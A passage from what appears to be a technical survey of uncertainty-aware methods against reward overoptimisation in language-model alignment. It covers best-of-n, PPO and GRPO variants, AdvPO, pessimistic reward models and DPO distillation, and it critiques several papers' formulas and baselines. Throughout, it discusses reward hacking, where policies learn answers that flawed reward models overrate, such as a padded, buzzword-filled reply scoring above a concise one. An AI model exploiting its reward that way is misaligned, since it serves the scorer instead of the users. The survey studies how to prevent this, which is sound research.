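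| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Limiting the shift helped most with OASST, the weakest reward model, but only brought accuracy back to about the level of a random answer. With the two strongest reward models, plain best-of-n did as well or slightly better. On MATH and parts of the MMLU exam benchmark, the limited method was ahead in six of eight comparisons, though mostly by less than the margins of error. The comparison also favours the limited method, because the team picked the best $\beta$ for each case but kept $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-n.

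Yu and colleagues' main results also come from an OASST reward model, so their gains may shrink with a stronger one. In their tests, two newer Skywork models performed worse than OASST on GSM8K and also lost accuracy at high $n$, so a newer reward model is not necessarily safe to use for selection. But these models have only 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, and the closest evidence on larger ones is Huang and colleagues' table.

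Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared limit too conservative because it restrains all unusual answers equally, including good ones. In their own comparison on GSM8K, the feature-prediction penalty performed better at high $n$ than the chi-squared limit, soft best-of-n, or best-of-n with a random number of samples. Combining the penalty with any of these gave results about as stable as the penalty alone.

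### When people disagree about the answer

The methods so far treat an uncertain score as a possible error. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses scores that are uncertain because people want different things. Given several ratings of each candidate, it selects the one with the highest entropic value, which is calculated with the same exponential formula that Hahami and colleagues derived for a pessimistic reward. A candidate that everyone rates 4 therefore beats one that half the raters give a 5 and the other half a 3.

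There are two reasons to penalise a spread in ratings, and they have different consequences. One is that a few ratings give an imprecise estimate of the average. With $K$ candidates, $m$ ratings of each and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the team's lower bound on a candidate's average subtracts a multiple of

$$\hat\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{m}},$$

plus a smaller term that is the same for all candidates. The penalty grows with $K$ because more candidates give more chances for a lucky average. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from 16 candidates to 512 raises it by about 27%, while collecting four times as many ratings halves it. The other reason is a dislike of answers that leave some users badly served. More ratings do not weaken that reason.

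Developers rarely have several human ratings for every candidate. Zou and colleagues therefore estimate disagreement from how much a reward model's scores vary when they perturb its input, and they check this estimate against human disagreement. They report less disagreement and fewer very poor outcomes, with competitive average quality. They also acknowledge that the guarantee for independent human ratings does not directly apply to this estimate. Scores may vary because the reward model is fragile rather than because people disagree.

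### Uncertainty during generation

All these rules apply only to complete answers. Some methods from 2026 act during generation, but they use the policy's uncertainty about the next token rather than uncertainty about the reward.

Wu, Li and colleagues studied this for code in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026). Their system tests a program as the policy writes it and returns to an earlier line when a test fails. It normally uses the error message to decide how far back to go. If the message gives no valid location, or the same location keeps failing, the system goes back to the statement where the policy was least certain. Across seven models, the full system's first-attempt solve rate was up to 26 percentage points higher than that of restarting with the same token budget. In an ablation, most of the improvement came from going back in response to test results, and a smaller part came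 from the uncertainty signal.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses a ranking model trained on personal preferences to steer the choice of token towards a higher predicted reward, but only when the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. The method therefore accounts for the policy's uncertainty but not the ranking model's. On an unfamiliar subject, both models may be uncertain, and the method would then rely most on the ranking model's predictions where they are least reliable.

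## Uncertainty in reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling uses each score once, to choose among answers that the policy has already written. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the scores, so an overrated answer becomes more common and the reward model then scores more answers like it. Training can use an uncertainty estimate to adjust the reward, the weight of each update, or the limit on how far the policy moves. Below, $u$ is an answer's uncertainty, $A$ its advantage, $w$ a weight between 0 and 1, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its reward.

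| Place | Change | Uncertain answer with a high score | Uncertain answer with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | $r \to r - \lambda u$ | Loses some of its lead | Falls further behind |
| Update weight | $A \to wA$ | Moves towards the group average | Moves towards the group average |
| Limit on policy change | $\beta \to \beta\sigma^2$ | Stays near its reference probability | Stays near its reference probability |

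The choice between a penalty and the other two changes matters most for answers whose scores are low and uncertain. A penalty trains the policy to avoid these answers, although some may be good answers that the reward model scores too low. With the other two changes, the policy learns less from any uncertain score, whether high or low.

### Subtracting the disagreement of LoRA adapters

The KL penalty already discourages unusual answers, but it can misfire on individual samples. It charges the policy $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each answer it writes. If training has halved the probability of a strange answer, the logarithm is −0.69, so the policy earns a small bonus whenever it still writes that answer. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, argue that this makes overoptimisation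 worse when the reward model also overrates the answer. They square the logarithm, so that it can never act as a bonus, and train the policy on the reward

$$r - \lambda(u - \bar u),$$

where $r$ is the mean score of five LoRA adapters, $u$ is the standard deviation of their scores, and $\bar u$ is the average $u$ of all answers so far. An answer loses reward only if the adapters disagree about it more than usual.

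Adapters on the same frozen model tend to give similar scores, so the method adds a term to the reward-model loss that pushes them apart. It stacks the adapters' $A$ matrices and maximises a ratio of two matrix norms that grows as their rows point in more varied directions. For two adapters with one row each, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

Adapters with different weights can still give similar scores where the reward is uncertain. The preference loss also fits only the adapters' average score to the labels, so five adapters that give a training pair margins of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same preference loss as five that give it 6, −2, 4, 0 and 2. How much the adapters disagree may therefore depend partly on the added term, and not only on what the data leave undetermined.

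Even so, the penalty worked in a fairly well-controlled test. Zhai and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts. A 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training pairs and evaluated the results. When the reward was the plain mean of the diversified adapters, the gold score still rose and then fell. Adding the penalty prevented the fall across four seeds, and the final proxy score was lower.

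Their comparison with ordinary PPO is harder to interpret, because PPO's reward came from a single, fully fine-tuned model. In the Llama-2-7B version, that model picked the preferred answer 68.5% of the time, against 72.0% for the adapters, so more accurate rewards may explain part of the gain. The gold model in that test had only 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward model, and was trained partly on the same human preference dataset.

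### Subtracting the overlap between rewards

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use a single reward model that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer. It learns both from ordinary preference labels, using

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\right], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2).$$

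When the mean rewards rank a pair the same way as its label, a smaller variance makes that label more likely, and when they disagree with the label, a larger variance does. The variance should therefore grow where labels conflict. When some of the training labels were reversed, the model's uncertainty rose until half of them were reversed and then fell, as expected, since labels conflict most at the halfway point. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models did not show this pattern. The model's uncertainty was also higher on maths, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat.

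The penalty does not use $\sigma$ directly, however. Sun and colleagues measure how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with that of each recent answer and take the average:

$$u = \text{average of } \sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2/v}\;\, e^{-d^2/(4v)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two means and $v$ is the sum of the two variances. A large overlap means that the reward model can hardly tell the answer from others. But this number depends on how typical the score is, as well as how uncertain it is. Suppose every answer has $\sigma = 1$, and the mean scores of recent answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With the team's $\lambda$ of 10, an answer that scores 0 loses 7.1 points, while answers that score 4 or −4 lose only 2.6. Their rewards become −7.1, 1.4 and −6.6. The best answer's lead over the average one has grown from 4 points to 8.5,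 and the worst answer now beats the average one, although all three were equally uncertain.

When uncertainty is measured by overlap, a wide distribution can count as less uncertain than a narrow one. An answer with $\sigma = 10$ has an overlap of 0.44 with an answer that has the same mean and $\sigma = 1$, whereas two identical distributions have an overlap of 1.

Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The policy's best win rate during training was 54.7% with their method, at step 960, and 49.1% with a standard reward model, at step 640. With an ensemble of five, the best win rate was 47.0% using the mean score, and the two pessimistic alternatives raised it to 47.8% (variance penalty) and 50.3% (lowest score).

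Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gave roughly the same performance as the standard reward model, which suggests that the penalty produced the gain. But the penalty may have helped by reshaping the scores rather than by accounting for uncertainty. A run that fixed $\sigma$ at the same value for every answer would separate the two explanations. The paper also tried several values of $\lambda$ for its own method but kept the ensemble's penalty at a strength from earlier work. It compared the methods by their highest win rates on the test prompts, which favours a method whose results fluctuate more.

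### Assuming the worst about the policy as a whole

A penalty on each answer takes a separate worst case for each one, even if no single reward function could be that wrong about all of them. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) look for the one reward function that would be worst for the policy's answers on average. Their method, AdvPO, keeps the reward model's embedding $e$ fixed and varies only the weights $\phi$ of its linear head. Plausible weights are those close to the trained weights $\hat\phi$:

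$$(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M(\phi-\hat\phi) \le b^2, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum e\,e^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all answers in the preference data and $\lambda$ here is a small constant. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's answers minus the average embedding of a set of reference answers, such as good answers written by people. The policy's worst-case lead over the reference answers is then

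$$\hat\phi^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

Suppose $M$ is the identity matrix, $b = 1$, and half of the policy's answers have one more unit of the first feature than the reference answers, while the other half have one more unit of the second. Penalizing each answer separately would subtract 1 from each. For the policy as a whole, $g$ is (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty is 0.71. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is generally less conservative than separate penalties.

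The matrix $M$ may overstate how much information the comparisons provide, because it adds up individual answers instead of the differences between the answers in each pair. If both answers in each of 100 pairs have one unit of rigour, those pairs add 200 to the entry for rigour, though they provide no evidence about whether people value rigour.

Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate during PPO, using a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The estimate rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew. On Reddit summaries, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, with about the same total size as the single reward model, tracked the gap less well, and using five did not help. Testing the estimate during PPO is more relevant to policy training than measuring its calibration on held-out pairs. But uncertainty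 and overoptimisation both tend to grow during training, so they could rise together even if the estimate cannot identify which answers in a batch are overrated.

The team then trained reward models on human preferences. GPT-4 tended to favour answers based on their position, so the team combined GPT-4's judgements with human labelling. The table shows AdvPO's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

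| Opponent | Assistant: wins, losses | Reddit summaries: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0%, 20.0% | 75.0%, 18.0% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5%, 25.0% | 55.0%, 39.0% |
| Penalty on each answer, same uncertainty estimate | 36.0%, 24.5% | 67.0%, 30.0% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74.0%, 17.0% |

PPO with reference answers is the fairest baseline for AdvPO. Against it, AdvPO's lead on summaries shrinks from 57 points to 16. Subtracting the score of a fixed reference answer does not change which policy is best under PPO, so the subtraction probably helps PPO by making learning steadier. The 16-point lead, and the 10.5-point lead on the assistant task, are better estimates of what uncertainty contributed.

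The penalty on each answer also beat plain PPO, by 33.5% to 27.0% on the assistant task and 50.0% to 30.0% on summaries. AdvPO beat the LoRA ensemble method by a much wider margin, 84.0% to 16.0% on summaries. This result contrasts with Zhai and colleagues' good results for the ensemble method, but a rival team implemented it here, and the two methods used different scores.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

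Developers can also build pessimism into the reward model before they train the policy. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it in repeated steps. They sample $n$ answers to a prompt, take the one with the highest score, and lower its score relative to a reference answer. At the same time, they keep the reward model's predictions close to the human labels. The full objective is

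$$\min_r\ \Big(V_r(\text{best-of-}n\text{ under } r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + c\,L(r),$$

where $V_r$ is average reward, $L$ is the usual preference loss, and a larger $c$ means less pessimism. Normally a policy and a reward model that train against each other are unstable. Best-of-n removes half of the problem, because it adapts to each new reward model without any training.

The method needs no variance estimate. It can lower a score freely where the labels provide little information about it, and lowers it less where a lower score would contradict them. For example, if annotators preferred lists of five items to plain paragraphs but never saw a list of thirty, the reward model can lower its score for a thirty-item list without predicting any label less accurately. The method cannot correct a mistake that the labels support.

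On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the original reward model beat the human-written summary 32.0% of the time, and the pessimistic reward model raised this to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also ran PPO on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference policy but generally matched or beat DPO and two more cautious variants of DPO. They conclude that distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of risk, because a KL penalty can suppress a good but unusual answer and still allow a bad one.

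The proof applies only to best-of-n, and only when the preference data cover the resulting policy. PPO can find answers that the reward model overrates but that best-of-n never sampled during the pessimistic fine-tuning. This fine-tuning takes extra compute, so the natural control would be an equally long run of ordinary reward-model training.

The pessimistic reward model still returns one number, so a later stage cannot adjust the pessimism if it optimises harder than best-of-n did.

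### How GRPO amplifies one unreliable score

GRPO compares each score with the others in its group, so one wrong score changes the advantage of every answer in the group. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, a padded answer full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20, and the group's mean is 9. The concise answer gets an advantage of −0.15, so training would make it less likely, while the padded one gets 1.66, close to the maximum of 1.73 for a group of four.

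The other two scores must add up to 8, and 5.5 and 2.5 reproduce the published advantages. If the padded answer had scored 5 instead of 20, the concise answer's advantage would have been 1.41.

Pan and colleagues' remedy starts from their quantile reward model, whose quantiles divide the possible ratings of an answer into bins of equal probability. They then use conformal prediction to set the width of the intervals. For each held-out answer, they find the smallest k for which the narrowest run of k neighbouring bins contains the real rating. To cover 90% of ratings with 999 held-out answers, they take the 900th smallest k. A new answer's interval is the narrowest run of that many neighbouring bins. The 90% coverage is an average over answers that resemble the held-out ones. Guaranteeing it for each kind of answer requires stronger assumptions, including that the predicted quantiles become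 accurate as data accumulate.

The team treats the interval's width as noise in the score. If the group's scores have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and answer $i$ has noise variance $N_i$, the new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{S}{S+N_i}\cdot\frac{r_i - m}{\sqrt S}, \qquad S = \max(0,\ s^2 - \bar N),$$

where $\bar N$ is the average noise variance. In practice, the team adds a tiny constant to $S$ to avoid dividing by zero. The first fraction is the same shrinkage factor that gives a posterior mean for a noisy score, applied here to the distance from the group's mean.

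This formula helps when the scores in a group hardly differ. For example, if the scores are 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.74, ordinary GRPO gives the highest one an advantage of 1.73. If each score has a noise variance of 0.0002, two thirds of the group's variance is noise, and the formula reduces that advantage to 1.0.

Pan and colleagues convert interval width to variance incorrectly. For a 90% interval, they divide the full width by 1.645 and square the result, but the central 90% of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so the full width is 3.29 standard deviations. Their noise variances are therefore four times too large. The table applies the original and corrected conversions to the example, assuming widths of 2 for the ordinary answers and 20 for the padded one.

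| Answer | Score | Width | GRPO | Published conversion | Corrected conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 8 | 2 | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Other | 5.5 | 2 | −0.53 | −1.14 | −0.59 |
| Other | 2.5 | 2 | −0.98 | −2.12 | −1.09 |
| Padded | 20 | 20 | 1.66 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The published conversion removes most of the padded answer's influence, as the team intends. With the corrected conversion, the padded answer keeps more than half of its advantage and is still the only answer that training makes more likely.

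The concise answer still gets a negative advantage in both versions. The group's mean is still 9 because the unreliable 20 counts fully towards it, and the smaller denominator makes the concise answer's advantage more negative. With the published conversion, the four advantages add up to −3.4 instead of 0, so the update mostly makes the group's answers less likely. If the mean weighted each score by the inverse of its noise variance, it would be about 5.4 and the concise answer would get a positive advantage.

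The published conversion also has a sharp threshold. If the padded answer's interval were 22 wide instead of 20, the average noise would exceed the group's variance, and $S$ and all four advantages would shrink to almost zero.

A more basic problem with treating the width as noise in the score is that the interval mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. If half of a thousand annotators rate an answer 3 and half rate it 5, the formula would treat its score as unreliable, although the average of 4 is estimated very precisely.

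It is still unclear whether any of this improves a policy. In the abstract of their June 2026 paper, Pan and colleagues say their method reduces reward hacking and improves alignment compared with standard GRPO, but their experiments train no policy. They test only how well each method predicts ratings for the half of the test answers it is most confident about. On those answers, their method explains 54.3% of the variance in ratings on HelpSteer and 79.4% on UltraFeedback, compared with 52.7% and 77.0% for the best alternatives. They leave broader tests of online training to future work.

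### Weighting whole prompts

GRPO also averages the updates from different prompts, and some of these updates conflict. *GUPO* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 563 pairs of prompts from the same batches and found that the updates pointed in opposing directions in 46.5% of the pairs. Batches with more conflict tended to improve the policy less.

One method estimates how much each prompt's update would vary if the parameters in the policy's last trainable layer were slightly different. It gives less weight to updates that vary more. Its developers report better results than with standard GRPO on several benchmarks.

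These results come from trained policies, but the uncertainty is about the update, not the reward. If a checker accepts the same wrong answer every time, the update can be consistent and still teach the policy the wrong thing. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes how stable an update's direction is, not whether it is correct. A developer could multiply this weight by a second weight based on reward uncertainty, since each addresses an error that the other does not.

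### Holding uncertain answers near the reference policy

The KL penalty normally has the same strength for every answer. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply it by the variance of the answer's reward:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

They give the best policy as $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/(\beta\sigma^2)}$, up to normalisation, and compare the exponent to the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh a return against its risk. This solution is wrong unless all answers have the same variance. The proof divides each answer's term by its own variance, which changes the objective. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

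$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)-c(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right),$$

where $c(x)$ is the constant that makes them do so.

The difference matters because reward scores have an arbitrary zero. Suppose the reference policy writes two answers equally often, and $\beta = 1$. The first has a reward of 2 and a variance of 2, and the second has a reward of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The published formula gives the second answer 73% of the probability. Subtracting 3 from both rewards should not change the probabilities, but the formula then gives the first answer 97%. The corrected solution gives the second answer 59% in both cases. As an answer's variance grows, its probability approaches $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference value, so the method is mildly pessimistic.

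The training algorithm uses the original objective, so the mistake does not invalidate the experiments. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-weighted penalty. Both groups used the same reward, the mean of ten heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model evaluated the policies. Average reward was 0.31 for the ordinary policies and 0.34 for the variance-weighted ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But 29% of the ordinary policies did worse than the untrained model, compared with 5% of the variance-weighted ones.

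This benefit is different from a higher win rate, and theory predicts it for a risk-averse developer. The team also proves that weighting by variance lowers the chance that the trained policy ends up worse than the reference policy, if the reward errors are unbiased and independent across answers. A bias toward long lists shared by all ten heads would violate both assumptions. The benefit also matters less to a developer with a reliable evaluation, who could discard a failed policy and train another.

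In six further tests, a large language model judged a text's aesthetic value by giving an interval on a scale from 1 to 100, meant to reflect how widely people's opinions would vary. The share of policies below the reference fell in every test, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in another, while average reward hardly changed.

These results are much less convincing. The training reward was a random number from the judge's interval, and the "true" reward was the midpoint of an interval from the same judge. The tests therefore added noise to the reward and then showed that the method works better under that noise. Training on the midpoint would have removed the noise with no downside. The spread was also aleatoric by design, so the tests don't show how the method performs when a reward model is wrong because it lacks data.

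### Would a better KL penalty do the same?

An uncertainty method has to compete with the KL penalty, which developers already tune. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular way to restrain a policy as of 2026, and notes that many other techniques last only one generation of models. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a strong enough KL penalty stopped overoptimisation even with a single reward model, though the policy improved less. Hahami and colleagues' formula also implies that the plain mean is almost the best reward to use when the penalty is strong.

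| Experiment | Baseline's KL penalty | Work to score an answer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, summaries | No search over strengths in the main results | Five adapters against one model | Gold model that also labelled the training data |
| Sun and colleagues | No search over strengths in the main results | One model in both | GPT-4o-mini |
| Zhang and colleagues, human preferences | No search over strengths in the main results | One model in both, plus a matrix product | GPT-4 and human labelling |
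| Banerjee and colleagues, GPT-2 | Set to give a similar divergence | Ten shared heads in both | Larger reward model with related origins |
| Banerjee and colleagues, language-model judges | Same starting coefficient, before multiplying by variance | Same judge in both | Midpoint from the same judge |

Only the GPT-2 experiment deals directly with the KL penalty. Banerjee and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.05 for the variance-weighted version, so that both moved about equally far from the reference model. The heads' scores had an average variance of just over 4 on benchmark answers, which makes the average weighted coefficient on those answers about 0.2, close to that of ordinary PPO. The lower failure rate is therefore unlikely to come from a stronger penalty overall.

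That explanation is more plausible with language-model judges. An interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the penalty 33 times as strong at the same coefficient. The software adjusted the coefficient during training to reach a target divergence, which may have partly corrected for this. A policy that barely changes from the reference will have an average reward close to the reference's and little variation between runs, much as the team observed.

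Zhang and colleagues found that AdvPO's policies stayed closer to the starting model than PPO's. PPO with a larger $\beta$ or earlier stopping might have ended at the same distance with a similar gold score. On summaries, Zhai and colleagues report a higher gold score at a smaller divergence than PPO. A stronger KL penalty would not easily produce that result, but their PPO baseline used a different reward model.

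A fair test would compare the best policy trained on an ensemble's mean score with the best policy trained on the same ensemble's penalised score, after trying a range of KL strengths for each. It would use one set of prompts to choose the KL strength and another for evaluation, with several seeds for every setting. With five strengths and four seeds, the two scores would require 40 training runs in total, a quarter of the number that Banerjee and colleagues needed for GPT-2 alone.

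## Uncertainty in offline preference training and distillation

During reinforcement learning, a developer can query the reward models again at every step. In offline preference training and distillation, the developer usually scores answers once, saves the result as a dataset and trains on that, so the policy can learn only from the uncertainty that the dataset records.

Suppose five reward models score two pairs of answers. On the confident pair, all five give the chosen answer 3 and the rejected answer 1. On the doubtful pair, they give the chosen answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the rejected answer 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The average scores are still 3 and 1, but the ranges overlap, and one model scores the rejected answer higher.

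| What the dataset stores | Confident pair | Doubtful pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning example | Text of the chosen answer | Text of the chosen answer |
| Preference pair | Chosen beats rejected | Chosen beats rejected |
| Mean margin | 2 | 2 |
| Mean predicted preference | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| All five margins | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | −1, 0, 2, 4, 5 |

The mean predicted preference keeps part of the difference between the two pairs. But five models that all gave a margin of 1 would also predict 0.73, so a mean of 0.73 could reflect either a large, uncertain margin or a small, certain one. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), Yun and colleagues train on soft labels like these but compute them from a single reward model's scores. A reward model that gave both pairs a margin of 2 would label both 0.88.

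Storing the five margins is also better than storing an interval for each answer, because constant offsets between reward models cancel in the margins.

### How DPO turns one label into certainty

DPO treats $\beta \log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ as the reward of an answer. For a pair with one label, its loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. The loss keeps falling however large $\Delta$ gets, from 0.13 at $\Delta = 2$ to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

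Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that direct preference optimization (DPO) with one label per pair drives the implicit rewards to infinity if each answer appears in only one pair and the policy can set each answer's probability freely. A larger $\beta$ can slow this but doesn't prevent it. The rewards diverge because the loss treats a single label as a unanimous preference. If three annotators had judged the pair and split two to one, the loss would be lowest at a reward margin of $\log 2$, or 0.69.

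The margin is infinite whenever the rejected answer has zero probability and the chosen answer has any probability above zero. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen answer, the rejected answer and gibberish a probability of one third each. A policy that writes the chosen answer once in a million attempts and gibberish the rest of the time has a DPO loss of zero.

Fisch and colleagues use a toy policy that ignores word order to show how training can push the probability of the chosen answer toward zero. Suppose the chosen answer is "It is Ramaphosa" and the rejected one is "It is Zuma". The two differ only in the name, so training keeps raising the probability of "Ramaphosa" relative to every other word. Eventually the policy writes "Ramaphosa Ramaphosa Ramaphosa" instead of the chosen answer.

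Identity preference optimisation (IPO) avoids infinite margins by giving every pair the same finite target margin, regardless of how strong the evidence is. For example, if answer 3 is labelled better than answer 2, and answer 2 better than answer 1, then adding a label that prefers answer 3 to answer 1 should strengthen the case for answer 3. Under IPO, the added label instead shrinks the margin between answers 3 and 1 by a third, because the new pair has the same target as the other two.

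### Distilling the score margin

Fisch and colleagues' alternative is to train an explicit reward model $r$ first and then make the policy's implicit margins match its margins:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a reward margin of 2, the loss is lowest when the policy has multiplied the odds of the first answer against the second by $e^2$, about 7.4. A larger factor raises the loss.

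The pairs need no human labels, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy because it scores each answer only once, before training. If the pairs cover every possible answer, the policy with the lowest loss is also the best policy under the KL-regularised objective. Real datasets cover very few answers, so this guarantee doesn't extend to other answers the policy might write.

Distillation adds the size of the reward margin, which an ordinary preference pair leaves out. But if the target is a single reward model's margin or an ensemble's mean margin, two pairs with a margin of 2 get the same target, even if one estimate is much less certain than the other.

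### A set of plausible reward models

To account for uncertainty, Fisch and colleagues replace the single reward model with a set $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible ones. The pessimistic objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_{r_i\in\mathcal{S}} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i]\Big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

It measures the policy's reward relative to the reference policy's, so constant offsets between reward models cancel. Like AdvPO, it takes the worst case for the policy as a whole, not for each answer. A small set of reward models may not contain a good one, while a very large set will contain some model that penalises any change.

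According to the team's theorem, this can be solved by finding the best policy for each reward model in the set and choosing the one closest to the reference policy, as measured by $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The theorem is wrong for a finite set of reward models. Suppose the reference policy writes two answers equally often and $\beta = 1$. One reward model scores the answers 4 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 4. The best policy for either model writes the answer that model scores higher 98% of the time. By the other model's scores, that policy is 1.93 points worse than the reference policy, even before the KL penalty. Keeping the reference policy unchanged matches its score under both models, so it is the better pessimistic choice.

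The proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which requires the set to include every weighted average of its members. In the example, the equal average gives both answers a score of 2, and the best policy under that average is the reference policy.

In training, the team minimises

$$\min_{r_i\in\mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i,\pi) + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

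where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term. With a single reward model, this does amount to pessimism over all reward functions with similar margins, because that set contains its own averages. With several separate reward models, it pulls the policy towards whichever one it can match most easily.

This still treats the two example pairs differently. The policy's implicit margins start at 0. On the doubtful pair, one reward model also gives a margin of 0, so the policy can keep its margin at 0. On the confident pair, every reward model gives 2, so the policy has to raise its margin. However, the team chooses one reward model for each batch of examples, so when a batch contains many other pairs, the chosen model might be one that gives the doubtful pair a margin of 5.

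### Thirty thousand pairs with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A gold reward model relabelled all the preference pairs and later scored the trained policies. It preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. The team built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, and the share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. For the ensemble, they drew five subsets from each training set, with the longer summary winning 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, and trained one reward model on each subset.

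All the methods improved on the starting policy at every level of bias. When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, every method that distilled a reward model significantly outperformed DPO and IPO ($p < 0.01$), and the ensemble was generally best. When it was preferred more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. DPO with the extra KL term but no distillation did no better than the distillation methods, so the finite targets seem to matter more than the KL term.

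When the data was biased towards short summaries, the policy often most closely matched a reward model with the opposite bias. The ensemble therefore helped by including reward models that didn't share the dataset's bias. The researchers knew which bias to expect and built the ensemble around it. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training run gave no improvement.

A developer who knows about a length bias could also train one reward model on a balanced subset. The team didn't report a comparison with such a model or with the plain mean of the five reward models. The experiment therefore shows that a well-chosen set of reward models helps, but not that using their disagreement is better than averaging them.

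Without an artificial bias, the methods performed similarly. The team trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness data and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble distillation against starting policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Single-model distillation against starting policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against starting policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
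| Ensemble distillation against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Single-model distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

### Penalising uncertain pairs

Other methods keep DPO's pairs and change how much each one counts. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained five reward models on different 90% samples of Anthropic's preference data and used their disagreement $u$ in two ways. The additive version changes the loss to

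$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta + u_{\text{chosen}} - u_{\text{rejected}}\big),$$

so the policy learns less from a pair whose chosen answer is uncertain. If both answers are equally uncertain, the terms cancel. The multiplicative version avoids this by multiplying each answer's implicit reward by $e^{u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength.

With GPT-2 Medium as the policy, the average reward on 500 test prompts was −0.03 before preference training, 0.00 after DPO, 0.02 for the best additive version and 0.10 for the best multiplicative one. The standard errors were about 0.01. On the 50 prompts with the most uncertain training-style answers, DPO scored −0.27 and the best multiplicative version −0.07. These scores came from the same five reward models, so the results lack an independent check.

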